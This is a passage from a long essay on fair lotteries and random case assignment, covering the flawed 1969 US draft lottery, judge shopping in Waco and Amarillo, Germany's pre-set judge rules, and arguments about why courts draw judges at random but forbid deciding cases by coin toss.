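Elster applies the same weights to a case with ten kidneys and twenty patients. Ten patients are young and would each gain 20 years of life from a kidney, and ten are old and would each gain 5. A weighted draw could by bad luck give most of the kidneys to old patients. Separate draws, for eight kidneys among the young and two among the old, would prevent this. They would add 170 years of life, compared with 200 if all ten kidneys went to the young. Elster tentatively rejects the weighted lottery because two young patients would be denied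 a kidney while two people with much less need received one. The objection is much weaker when one group would gain ten years and the other nine.

A weighted lottery also requires a number for each claim. Elster doubts that anyone can compare the social usefulness of a tax lawyer and a public defender, or how much a teenager and a middle-aged man need the same treatment. When a hospital can't tell which of two claims is stronger, an equal draw is easier to defend than weights it made up.

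Unequal weights can be appropriate for equal claims too. In a dilemma invented by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, a lifeboat will sink unless one of three people goes overboard. The captain has to stay to steer. If the old man goes, the other two have an 80 per cent chance of survival, and if the strong young man goes, they have a 50 per cent chance. Drawing straws gives the two men equal chances of staying in the boat, but the old man's chance of surviving is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, while the young man's is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Elster calculates that to equalize their chances of survival, the draw should give the old man an 8 in 13 chance of staying in the boat. Each man then has a 4 in 13 chance of surviving, or about 31 per cent.

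### Why not use alphabetical order?

If several people have equal claims, an institution could take them in alphabetical order. Once it announces this rule, no official can move a friend up the list, and anyone can check the result. The rule therefore keeps out many bad reasons without a draw.

However, whoever chose the rule may have known whom it would favour. If the institution uses it repeatedly, Adams always wins and Zimmerman always loses. Surnames can also be related to ethnicity or religion. One New Jersey court sorted potential jurors by the fifth letter of their surnames, and some panels ended up with many Jewish names because names like Wiseman and Feldman have the same fifth letter. Height and beauty, which one philosopher suggested as tie-breakers, have a similar problem. Tall and beautiful people already tend to earn more, so favouring them would add to their advantage.

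Fixed rules are also a problem because people can predict their results. If a government can choose an election date, it will pick a time when it is popular. If the law fixes the date, the government can time its economic policy to suit. Elster notes that a randomly chosen date would prevent both. But the draw would have to happen shortly before the election, because a random date announced years ahead is as easy to plan for as any other. Likewise, a defendant who knows the jurors' names long before a trial has time to bribe them, even if the court drew the names by lot.

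| Method | Officials can favour someone | People can act on the result in advance | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides each case | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Alphabetical order | Only through the choice of rule | Yes | No |
| A draw held long in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| A draw held at the last moment | No | No | Yes |

A rule fixed in advance can still give an unpredictable result if it depends on an event nobody can foresee or control. Gataker, the clergyman who wrote about lots in 1619, imagined two travellers who let the flight of the next bird decide which road to take. In case one traveller is good at predicting birds, Elster suggests a version of "I cut, you choose", in which one names the event and the other decides which result stands for which road.

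Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, asks whether the United States needed a lottery to order men for the draft by birthday, since boys are born all year round. The government could have called men in calendar order, starting with those born on 1 January. Nobody can change his birthday, and local officials would have had no say in the order. But men born in January would have known for years that they would go first, and men born in December would never have run the same risk. To order men with the same birthday, the government also drew the 26 letters of the alphabet by lot and ranked the men by their initials.

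### The draft lottery of 1969

Before the lottery, local draft boards had wide discretion over whom to call up for the Vietnam War. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2020), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, report that poor men, black men and high school graduates were among the groups conscripted at higher rates. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a "Fair And Impartial Random" system to select among equally eligible men, with "equal and uniform treatment for all men in like circumstances". The proposal combined both arguments, because it would end the boards' control over the order of call and make men equally liable to serve. Congress refused at first, but Richard Nixon later persuaded it to allow a lottery.

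On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television, each containing a date. The first was 14 September, so men born on that day received number 1 and would be drafted first. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, repeats a newspaper account of how two officials had filled the bowl. They put the January capsules in a box, added the February ones and pushed the two groups together with a cardboard divider, then did the same for each later month. As a result, they mixed the January capsules with others eleven times but the December capsules only once. One of them shook the box and carried it up and down three flights of stairs. They then poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

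In a fair draw, the average number for each month should be close to 183.5. These are the averages Fienberg reported. A low number means an early call.

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
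| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

The averages for the first six months are all above 183.5, and those for the last six are all below it. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve months are above average, and only two of them split the year into its first and second halves. The probability of such a split by luck is about 1 in 462. Two weeks after the draw, The Harvard Crimson (1969) published a similar estimate of about one in 500 and reported that the first 100 dates drawn included 15 in December and only 6 in January.

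In Starr's analysis of the individual dates, 109 of the 183 dates in the second half of the year received a number in the lower half, compared with 74 of the 183 in the first half. A fair draw would produce a difference this large less than once in 2,000 times. On average, each day later in the year lowered a man's number by 0.226, or about 80 places between the beginning of January and the end of December. A fair draw would produce so strong a trend less than once in 20,000 times.

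Nobody seems to have planned this bias. Wasserman opens with Elster's question of whether a badly mixed lottery is unfair if nobody intended the bias or knew about it. By Stone's principle, the lottery mostly worked, since neither a board's opinion of a man nor his family's influence could change his number. But the poor mixing made it possible for bad reasons to affect the draw. An official who knew how the capsules lay in the box and had a son born in December could have poured them out from the other end.

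Nobody knows whether the men had equal chances, because the official in charge did not toss a coin to choose which end of the box to pour from, and did not know which end he had used. A coin toss might have made the December capsules equally likely to land at the top or the bottom of the bowl. A man born in December would then have had about the same chance of an early call as one born in January, although men born in the same month would still have tended to be lucky or unlucky together.

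The draft lottery of 1940 had also suffered from poor mixing, but with less serious consequences. Local boards had shuffled the men's registration cards before numbering them, so the numbers were arbitrary and the bias did not disadvantage any particular group. In 1969 the capsules contained birthdays, so men born late in the year were more likely to be drafted.

Nixon wanted the problem corrected, and the new director of the draft, Curtis Tarr, sent an officer to consult statisticians. The most helpful was John Tukey of Princeton, who had already drafted testimony on the subject for a Senate committee. Tukey recommended combining several random devices, so that a fault in one would do less harm. For example, two people who distrust each other's coins can each toss one and decide by whether the results match. If both coins land heads 60 per cent of the time, the probability of a match is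 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, which is much closer to even than either coin alone. If one coin is fair, the probability is exactly 1/2, even if the other has two heads.

For the draw of July 1970, the National Bureau of Standards supplied 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers from 1 to 365. Officials picked one of each and loaded the capsules in those orders into two transparent cylinders, one for dates and one for numbers. Johnson and colleagues think the idea of loading the capsules in random order may have come from Jonathan Still, a graduate student who had written to the draft authorities and received a form letter in reply. The cylinders turned for an hour before the draw and several more times between selections. This time, 88 of the 183 dates in the second half of the year received a number in the lower half, against 94 of the 182 dates in the first half, a difference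 that chance could easily produce.

A perfect draw gives equal chances only to the people in it. Shkurko, in *Social Randomization*, warns that whoever controls the list of options can make a lottery unfair without tampering with the draw. The draft lottery decided the order in which eligible men would be called up, but other people still decided who was eligible.

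## Assigning judges to cases by lot

In US federal courts, the plaintiff often controls which judges are in the draw. Suing in one courthouse may lead to a draw among a dozen judges, while suing in another courthouse of the same court may guarantee a particular judge. *Judge shopping* is filing a case where a preferred judge is likely to hear it. It is narrower than *forum shopping*, which is choosing a court for any advantage it offers, such as its juries or procedures. American lawyers accept forum shopping as an ordinary part of litigation, as *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) points out, but judge shopping is much more controversial.

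### How a case reaches a judge

The United States has 94 federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. Under section 137 of title 28 of the United States Code, the judges of each court divide the work by their own rules and orders, with oversight from the chief judge. A majority of the judges can adopt local rules after notifying the public and inviting comment, according to *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023), which requests a national rule on assignment.

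The plaintiff first chooses a district that the law allows for that kind of case. Many districts are large and have several divisions, each with its own courthouse, so the plaintiff may also choose a division. The clerk then checks whether the case falls under an exception to the draw. If it does not, the clerk draws from the judges who take that kind of case. In most districts with divisions, the draw includes only the division's own judges. If the division has only one judge, the case goes to that judge without a draw, and anyone can work out the assignment before filing.

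Macfarlane (2024), in *Constitutional Case Assignment*, reviewed hundreds of local rules and orders and found many departures from random assignment. Senior judges, who are semi-retired, can choose the categories of cases they hear. Some courts have let judges pass their patent cases to colleagues who volunteered for them, and many send prisoners' petitions to designated judges. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that "a party has no due process right to random case assignment".

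The most important exception is for related cases. A new case that is closely connected with an earlier one usually goes to the same judge, so that a second judge does not have to learn the same facts. The exception can also prevent judge shopping, because without it a plaintiff could keep withdrawing and refiling a case until it went to the judge they wanted. With 12 judges, five attempts would give a 35 per cent chance of getting a particular judge, compared with 8 per cent for one attempt.

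### What a draw keeps out

A chief judge, like a litigant, might want to choose who hears a case. In 1998 Norma Holloway Johnson, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, assigned the criminal cases of two friends of President Bill Clinton to judges he had appointed. A local rule allowed her to choose judges for cases likely to be long, and an inquiry later cleared her of any political motive. But the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had already warned that the assignments might damage public confidence in the courts. Drawing the judges by lot would have prevented her from steering the cases and protected her from suspicion of doing so.

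Judges can also steer cases to themselves. *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2014) describes how Judge Shira Scheindlin of New York was randomly assigned a lawsuit in 1999 about the city police's practice of stopping and frisking people. Over the next 14 years she received a series of major cases on the same subject through the related-cases rule, which let her alone decide whether to accept them. In 2013 she ordered sweeping changes to the police's methods. Macfarlane argues that a judge who can collect cases of one kind is no longer neutral, and gains an influence over that area of law that should belong to an appeals court.

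A draw also makes it harder to bribe or threaten the judge in advance. To be sure of controlling the result, a defendant would have to corrupt all 12 judges before the draw, and any of them could report the attempt.

Blocking these influences requires a draw that nobody can predict or control, but it does not require equal chances. A court can give a semi-retired judge half as many cases as the others without letting anyone choose that judge. Sharing the work too evenly can make the draw easier to predict. Suppose a clerk draws from 12 cards, one for each judge, and puts none back until all 12 are drawn. A lawyer who has seen ten names come up knows that the next case will go to one of the other two judges. Clinical trials that randomize patients in short blocks have the same weakness.

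The draw also ignores good reasons for choosing a judge, such as knowledge of the subject. Under Stone's lottery principle, the draw is justified if keeping out bad reasons is more important than using the good ones.

### The patent judge in Waco

In September 2018 Alan Albright, who had spent nearly two decades as an intellectual property litigator, became the only federal district judge in Waco, Texas. He said in speeches and interviews that he wanted patent cases. Waco had been getting about three per quarter. Over the next three years the Western District of Texas, which includes Waco and Austin, received about 140 per quarter, almost all of them Albright's. In 2021 one in four patent cases in the country went to Waco. The city has no significant technology industry, but a plaintiff could sue a company there if it had a place of business anywhere in the district.

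One attraction was that Albright scheduled trials for about 18 months after a case began. A company accused of infringing a patent can ask a board at the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel it, but a review takes about 18 months. The board often refused to start one if a trial was due before the review would end, so an early trial date could protect a weak patent.

On 25 July 2022, after two senators complained and the Chief Justice called for a study, the district's chief judge ordered that each new patent case filed in Waco be assigned by lot to one of 12 judges. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, used this change to measure how much plaintiffs had valued being able to choose Albright. They later published the study in a journal as *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026).

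They counted patent cases filed between July 2017 and October 2023, leaving out related cases after the order because those did not go through the draw. To account for any nationwide fall in patent suits, they compared the change in the Western District with changes in other district courts over the same months, using 79 courts in all. Albright's share of new cases filed in Waco fell from 100 per cent to an average of 11 per cent a month. Relative to the other courts, new filings in the district fell by about 54 a month, or 71 per cent, from an average of 76 to 22. A second comparison, with a weighted mix of the ten next most popular courts, also showed a large and immediate drop.

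An invented example shows why a draw can have such a large effect. Suppose a plaintiff would gain $100,000 more with Albright than with any other judge, but would give up $30,000 by suing in Waco instead of in the best court elsewhere. If Albright is certain to get the case, the plaintiff is $70,000 better off in Waco. An 11 per cent chance of getting him is worth only $11,000 on average, which is less than the $30,000 given up, so the plaintiff does better elsewhere. Most plaintiffs who had sued in Waco before the order stopped filing new cases there.

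Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear sign that the missing cases had moved to other courts, but earlier research by two of them suggested that about two thirds of the cases Albright attracted would otherwise have gone to another district and the rest would never have been filed. The fall in cases in Waco therefore shows how much plaintiffs wanted Albright, but not how much patent litigation random assignment prevented.

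The order also made it possible to compare Albright with his colleagues, because a draw now decided which new cases he got. Before the order, any difference between his cases and theirs might have arisen because plaintiffs with weak patents sought him out.

| Randomly assigned cases | Albright | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the comparison | 34 | 164 |
| Defendant asked to pause the case during a patent review | 0 | 3 |
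| Defendant argued that the invention was not patentable subject matter | 0 | 4 |
| Average days from filing to the scheduled trial | 718 (11 cases) | 856 (16 cases) |
| Settled, of the cases that had ended | 22 of 26 | 131 of 150 |

After adjusting for the month of filing, Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that Albright scheduled trials 212 days earlier than the other judges. This is a large difference, though it comes from only 27 cases and concerns planned rather than actual dates. They also report that defendants before Albright were significantly less likely to make either of the two requests in the table, presumably because they expected him to refuse. The evidence about requests is very weak. If the judge made no difference to what defendants did, a fair draw would still have sent all three cases with a request for a pause to other judges 57 per cent of the time, and all four cases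 in the next row 47 per cent of the time.

Albright also had a puzzlingly large share of the cases in the comparison, 34 of 198, or 17 per cent, when the average monthly share was 11 per cent. At least ten judges were available throughout the study, and even with only ten, a fair draw would give a particular judge 34 or more of the 198 cases less than once in 700 times. Some related cases may have remained in the data, although Ganglmair and colleagues tried to remove them.

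Related cases certainly weakened the order at first. In RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases*, a company that sells data on patent disputes reported that filings had partly recovered by the end of 2022 and that Albright was still getting a disproportionate number. A plaintiff who already had a case before him could return with a new one on the same patent. In June 2024, according to the industry blog Patent Progress (2024), the district's next chief judge began requiring plaintiffs to justify any claim that a new case was related to an old one. Albright was due to leave the bench in the summer of 2026. By then he was no longer even the leading patent judge in his own district, according to Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?*

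Two of the three researchers, Helmers and Love, received funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are often sued in these cases. This is a reason for caution about their account of Albright's methods, but it matters less for the fall in filings, which is very large and which anyone can check in court records. The study does not measure whether decisions became more accurate or fairer. Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as replacing a fast, possibly biased expert with slower judges who may be less biased but know less about patents.

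### The national policy and its aftermath

Single-judge divisions became a national controversy because of lawsuits against the federal government. In 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas. Conservative groups and state governments brought cases there from elsewhere, and he issued nationwide orders, including one suspending the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. The law professor Stephen Vladeck examined 28 lawsuits that Texas had brought against the Biden administration. Texas had filed 20 of them in federal districts in Texas, and 19 of those went to judges appointed by Republican presidents (Casady, 2022).

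In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, announced that courts should assign judges by a district-wide draw in any civil case that seeks to block or compel a state or federal government action. Courts could still send other cases to a division's only judge. The committee behind the policy reasoned that having a nearby judge matters less when a ruling may affect a whole state or the whole country, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024).

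But the Conference's guidance to the courts was not binding. Later that month, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas told Congress that its judges had discussed the matter and that their "consensus was not to make any change". Members of Congress had introduced several bills that would have forced the courts to act. One would have capped any judge's chance of being assigned a case at 25 per cent.

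By September 2026 the Justice Department was increasingly filing its own cases in the Northern District of Texas, which gave the district's chief judge, Reed O'Connor, great influence over national policy. The *New York Times* reporter Mattathias Schwartz told the public radio station KERA News that month that the Trump administration calls individual judges "rogue" when they block its policies, but does not complain when a single judge in North Texas rules in its favour.

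Republicans have also proposed random assignment, but mainly to stop judges from steering cases. In July 2026 Senator Eric Schmitt announced the BOASBERG Act, a bill that would require judges to be drawn at random and forbid chief judges to influence who hears high-profile disputes (Miller 2026, *GOP senator unveils BOASBERG Act to stop 'rogue' judges*). The name refers to James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, which already had a rule requiring random assignment. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reports that observers of the courts doubted the bill would make much difference.

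Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for courts, but only conservatives shop for individual judges. They conclude that the 2024 policy has not curbed either practice, and neither has *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted judges' power to block a policy nationwide. They describe the evidence so far as limited (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping*, 2026).

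The two sides may differ partly because they have unequal opportunities to choose a judge. The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal policy institute that joined Shanor's proposal, says that liberal plaintiffs have fewer such opportunities because most single-judge divisions have conservative judges.

The district at the centre of the dispute refused to hold draws, so the failure of the 2024 policy is not good evidence that draws don't work. When the court in Waco introduced one, plaintiffs reacted quickly. But the Waco result may not carry over to political cases. A district-wide draw there greatly reduced plaintiffs' chances of getting what they wanted because Albright differed from his colleagues. If 18 of a district's 20 judges are likely to favour a plaintiff, a district-wide draw only lowers the chance of getting a friendly judge from 100 to 90 per cent. Klerman and Klerman therefore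 recommend drawing from judges across the whole country for cases of national importance.

*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues instead that litigants value judge shopping too much to give it up, and that the only realistic solution may be to let both parties do some of it. For example, a court could draw five judges and let each side reject two. The remaining judge would probably be less extreme than one the plaintiff chose alone, although a lawyer with better information would still have an advantage.

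### Local judges and independent courts

Federal districts are split into divisions so that people with ordinary disputes don't have to travel hundreds of miles to a courtroom. The Western District of Texas, for example, covers more than 50 counties. A judge who lives nearby may also understand the community better. In his 2021 report on the federal courts, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote of the value of judges who are "tied to their communities". Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, agrees that divisions were meant to give people better access to justice, but argues that Texas has exploited them in lawsuits against federal agencies.

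This objection is strong for a dispute between two neighbours in Amarillo, but weak for a challenge to a national drug approval by people who chose Amarillo for its judge. Shanor's proposal follows this distinction by requiring a draw only when the plaintiff seeks an order that may extend beyond the district. Two large districts, the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, already go further by including all their judges in the draw wherever the plaintiff files. Judges or litigants may have to travel more, but the practice shows that a district with many divisions can manage without local assignment.

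The other objection is that each court should run its own affairs. Its judges know their workloads, and a national rule might not suit a district with long distances or many vacancies. Section 137 gives courts power over case assignment. Some judges joined a Republican senator and a law professor in criticizing the 2024 policy. Macfarlane replies in her 2024 article that Congress has the constitutional power to change how cases are assigned, because it gave the courts their authority over assignment. Leaving the decision to the courts also creates a conflict of interest, because judges who gain influence from the existing rules help decide whether to keep them.

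### Checking whether a draw was random

Courts and scholars often describe assignments as random without much evidence. Federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges, and many studies of judicial behaviour have assumed that these panels are random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested this assumption on more than 10,000 panels from the 12 regional appeals courts between 2008 and 2013. For each court and year, they used a computer to repeatedly draw hypothetical panels from the judges who had served. They then checked whether Republican appointees were spread across the real panels as they would be in a random draw.

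In several courts, judges were not assigned to panels at random. Chilton and Levy say with roughly 97 per cent confidence that chance alone cannot explain the overall pattern of assignments. They do not suspect anyone of choosing panels to influence decisions. Court staff must allow for holidays, illness and conflicts of interest, and avoid giving a judge several weeks of hearings in a row. If a court's semi-retired judges are more conservative than the rest, even a rule against putting two of them on the same panel would change the political mix of its panels.

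Departures of this kind may cause a researcher who assumes random panels to get a wrong estimate of how judges influence each other. Litigants have less reason to worry, as long as the staff form the panels before they know which cases each panel will hear and a draw then matches cases with panels.

In a 2024 article, Macfarlane questions the draw in the Southern District of Florida. Judge Aileen Cannon received three cases involving Donald Trump in less than a year, including the criminal case over classified documents in June 2023. The clerk explained that some senior judges had probably reached their yearly quotas by then, which made Cannon more likely to get that case. Macfarlane objects that this cannot explain a case from January. But a coincidence noticed afterwards is weak evidence that someone steered the cases. If ten judges have equal chances, the probability that the same judge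 gets all three cases is 1/100, and if quotas leave only four judges in the draw, it is 1/16. Many litigants have several cases in the federal courts, so some of them will get the same judge three times by chance.

Statistical audits are also bad at detecting occasional steering. Suppose a court with ten judges has 1,000 cases a year, and an official secretly sends the five most important to a friend among the judges and assigns the rest by fair lot. The friend will receive an average of 104.5 cases instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves a judge's total by nine or ten, so nobody would notice the extra cases. A test limited to important cases would be more sensitive, but somebody would have to define "important" without looking at which judge got each case.

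For this reason, it is better if people can check the draw itself. When Marcondes and colleagues studied Brazil's Supreme Court, the parties to its cases could not do this because they did not know what procedure the court used. The three statisticians proposed a model for testing the court's assignments, but also argued that any such draw should be transparent and open to a full audit.

A court can let several people contribute to the draw without making the result predictable. Suppose it numbers 12 judges from 0 to 11. The clerk, a representative of the local lawyers and an outside auditor each put a whole number from 0 to 11 in a sealed envelope. They open the envelopes in public, add up the numbers and divide by 12, and the remainder identifies the judge. If the numbers are 7, 10 and 3, the total is 20, the remainder is 8, and judge 8 gets the case. As long as one of the three picks a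 number at random and keeps it secret, every judge has the same chance, even if the other two are conspiring. The envelopes must be sealed because anyone who saw the other two numbers before choosing a third could pick the judge. Tukey's method of combining two suspect coins works on the same principle.

Even this procedure includes no check on which judges were in the draw, or on whether the clerk was right to treat a case as related to an earlier one. In her 2014 article, Macfarlane proposes that the court in New York publish all its assignment decisions and let the parties challenge a judge's claim that cases are related.

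### Germany's judge fixed in advance

Germany tries to prevent cases from being steered to particular judges by using rules set in advance instead of a draw. Article 101 of its constitution, the Basic Law, provides that nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. Before each year starts, a committee of judges in each court adopts a plan that distributes future cases by general criteria, such as the subject, the first letter of a party's surname or the order of arrival. The committee can change the plan during the year only for limited reasons, such as illness or an excessive workload. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court held that when a panel has more members than a case needs, written rules must also settle in advance which of them will take part.

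This prevents a German court president from doing what Johnson did in Washington, since the plan fixes the judge before anybody knows what cases will come. The plan is also easier to audit than a draw, where an unusual result might just be luck. Anyone with the plan and the details of a case can work out who should have heard it, and so can spot even a single wrong assignment.

But litigants can read the plan too. If the court assigns cases by the defendant's surname, a plaintiff with a claim against both Adler and Zimmermann may be able to choose the judge by deciding whom to sue. If it assigns them in order of arrival, a lawyer who knows how many cases have come in that day can time the filing to get a particular judge. Courts can make this harder, for example by shuffling the day's cases before numbering them, but that amounts to adding a random draw. The German system is therefore well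 suited to stopping officials from steering cases, but less suited to stopping litigants from doing so.

A fixed rule doesn't help if the court ignores it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was supposed to select judges for its panels in alphabetical order. *In practice or just on paper?* compared the rule with the tribunal's actual panels from 2011 to 2014 and found that the tribunal had seldom followed it fully. The rule was deterministic, so the researchers could check each case against it.

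### Filling the bench by lot in Switzerland

A Swiss proposal would have used a lottery at an earlier stage, to decide who became a judge. The Swiss parliament elects Federal Supreme Court judges for renewable six-year terms. By custom, the parties divide the seats roughly in proportion to their strength in parliament, and judges pay part of their salary to the party that supports them. Critics say this system makes judges dependent on politicians and largely excludes lawyers who belong to no party.

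Under the Justice Initiative, a group of experts would have selected candidates for their professional and personal suitability, and a draw among those candidates would have filled the vacancies. The draw would have kept party loyalty out of the final choice. Judges could then have stayed until five years after the normal retirement age without facing re-election. But the government would have appointed the experts, so anyone who wanted to influence the court could have tried to influence them instead. Opponents also argued that judges need the democratic legitimacy that election by parliament gives them, and that a lottery would choose the luckiest candidate, not the best one.

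About 68 per cent of Swiss voters rejected the initiative in November 2021. Choosing the court's judges by lot would have loosened their ties to the parties, but the court would still have needed a draw or a fixed rule to assign them to particular cases.

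## Why courts draw their judges but not their verdicts

A court that assigns judges by lot may punish a judge who decides a case the same way. In December 2001, Helen Brown, a family court judge in Detroit, had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father and Christmas Day with their grandparents, or the reverse. She thought both sides had equally good arguments. When they could not agree, she tossed a coin, although the grandfather and his lawyer objected. The father called heads and got Christmas Eve. The Michigan Supreme Court publicly censured her (*In Re Brown*, 2003), partly for an unrelated matter involving a charity, and she promised never to settle a dispute by coin again.

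In 2007 Virginia's highest court removed Judge James Shull from office. He had twice tossed a coin to decide which parent would get the better part of a holiday with their child. More seriously, in another case he had made a woman lower her trousers in court to show him a wound. Writing for the court in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Keenan (2007) objected that tossing a coin suggests that courts "subject litigants to games of chance in serious matters". Samaha describes similar cases, including that of a New York judge who lost the right to hold judicial office after tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence.

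Judges accept lotteries in some settings. They have upheld a city's lottery for building permits and suggested one for public housing. Some men sued over the 1969 draft lottery, complaining that it was not random enough, and a federal judge took the complaint seriously. Some state courts draw lots themselves to assign the plots when they divide jointly owned land into plots of equal value. That is the only exception Samaha found to the rule against deciding cases by lot.

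But drawing a judge at random can also decide the case. If one of a court's ten judges would rule for the plaintiff and the other nine for the defendant, a fair draw gives the plaintiff a one in ten chance of winning. Samaha asks how courts can condemn deciding cases by coin toss and still assign judges at random.

### How much depends on the judge

If all judges decided alike, it would not matter who heard a case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) measures how much US immigration judges differ in their asylum decisions. It covers 78,459 decisions made between January 2000 and August 2004, all on applicants from countries that produce many successful claims. Clerks assign nearly all cases within a court at random, so judges in the same court should receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims.

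| Court | Average grant rate | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Judges far from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 52% | 6% | 91% | 9 of 31 |
| Los Angeles | 41% | 10% | 83% | 7 of 22 |
| Miami | 23% | 3% | 75% | 8 of 24 |

The table includes only judges who decided at least 100 of these cases. "Far from the average" means that a judge's rate was more than 50 per cent above or below the court's rate, so in New York, below 26 or above 78 per cent.

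Luck in the draw cannot explain gaps this large. The strictest judge in Miami granted 27 of 958 claims. A judge granting claims at the court's average rate would have granted about 220, and chance would typically move that total by only about 13. Differences in applicants' nationality do not explain the gaps either. One Miami judge granted 5 per cent of claims from Colombian applicants, and another granted 88 per cent.

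If those two judges received comparable cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for two judges who each tossed a coin. Those two judges are the extremes in one court, and most pairs would disagree less often. But similar grant rates don't prove that judges agree, since two judges could each grant half the claims and choose entirely different halves.

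An unusual grant rate does not show that a judge is wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with a very high rate may be deciding fairly while stricter judges pull down the average. Some of their other comparisons involve applicants who were not assigned by lot. For example, Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando, but the cases in the two cities may have differed. The study also found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and previous job, but assigning cases to judges by lot does not separate the effects of these traits from those of the judge's other characteristics.

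*Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a report from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, finds that the differences between immigration judges have grown. It mentions pressure to clear a backlog as a possible cause, but the evidence does not establish the cause.

Research on criminal sentences goes back at least to 1933, when Frederick Gaudet and colleagues compared judges who took cases in rotation. Samaha also cites a 2008 study by David Abrams and colleagues, which found that some state trial judges were more likely than others to imprison African American defendants, but found no statistically significant difference between judges in sentence length. The draw may therefore matter much more for some decisions than for others.

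### Three reasons to draw the judge

Judges probably adopted random case assignment for their own convenience. It takes little effort, gives each judge a varied workload, and spares them from trusting a chief judge to hand out cases. Samaha offers three reasons that litigants and the public could also accept.

Courts draw judges at random partly because there are too few good ones to hear every case. In 2007 the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York had 28 judgeships and more than 17,000 new cases. Auctioning the best judges would favour the rich, and serving litigants in order of arrival would not work because the two sides of a case want different judges. A draw gives every litigant the same chance of getting a good judge.

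This defence works better for differences in ideology than in ability. Suppose a court has two judges, one who knows patents and one who knows employment law. Each decides 90 per cent of cases correctly in their own field and 70 per cent in the other's. Assigning cases at random produces correct decisions 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 90 per cent if each judge hears only cases in their own field. Samaha admits this drawback, but replies that matching requires somebody to decide which judges are good at what, which invites disagreement and abuse. A large court could group its judges by expertise and draw within each group.

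Samaha's second defence of the draw is that it respects the appointments process. If one party's presidents appointed six of a court's ten judges, those six will hear about 60 per cent of the cases. People who dislike that mix can complain to the politicians who appointed the judges. This argument gives little support to the draw in asylum cases, where the differences between judges are so large. The attorney general appoints immigration judges without a Senate vote, so their mix has a weaker democratic basis. Samaha himself says his argument is mainly about courts with appointed judges, rather than government agencies.

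Finally, the draw creates a natural experiment. Because judges receive similar cases, researchers can learn how the judges differ, and politicians can use the results when they choose new ones. Samaha uses this benefit as a tiebreaker between the draw and its strongest rival, but acknowledges that scholars may be biased in favour of it. The benefit would also be a poor answer to someone who lost because of a bad judge, since it treats that person's case as a way to collect data.

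### Why the judge may not toss a coin

Samaha doubts that courts should never decide by coin toss. He thinks that, in theory, Judge Brown deserved encouragement more than a rebuke. A judge who is not allowed to admit to a tie has to pretend to be certain, and may let prejudice settle the matter. The law also has tiebreakers, which can be hard to defend. In a civil case, the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Supreme Court has allowed states to require a death sentence when the arguments for and against it are equally strong.

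Even so, he thinks the ban may be the best rule for fallible judges. Deciding every case by coin toss would be absurd, because someone with no evidence could sue for $1 million and win $500,000 on average. The realistic alternative is to allow a toss only when a case is still tied after the judge has done enough work on it. But "enough" is hard to define, and nobody can easily check how hard a judge tried.

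Suppose 100 cases look tied at first. With more work, a judge would decide 90 of them with 80 per cent accuracy, and the other ten would remain tied. A lazy judge who tosses a coin in all 100 gets, on average, 45 of the 90 right instead of 72. If banning the coin makes the judge do the work, it prevents 27 mistakes, though it also forbids a reasonable toss in the ten tied cases. If the judge follows a first impression instead, the ban may prevent no mistakes. Samaha recognizes this danger and does not consider his conclusion firm.

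He also considers public opinion. People who hear about a coin toss may think the judge is lazy or arrogant, even if the judge worked hard on the case first. Careful judges would therefore avoid tossing coins even if the law allowed it.

### Whether giving reasons makes the difference

It may be consistent to draw judges at random but not verdicts if a randomly drawn judge still owes the parties a reasoned decision. The judge has to listen to both sides, apply the law to the evidence and, in many cases, explain the result, while a coin does none of this. The legal scholar John Coons made a similar point in 1987, writing that random assignment preserves "the opportunity to persuade a rational arbiter".

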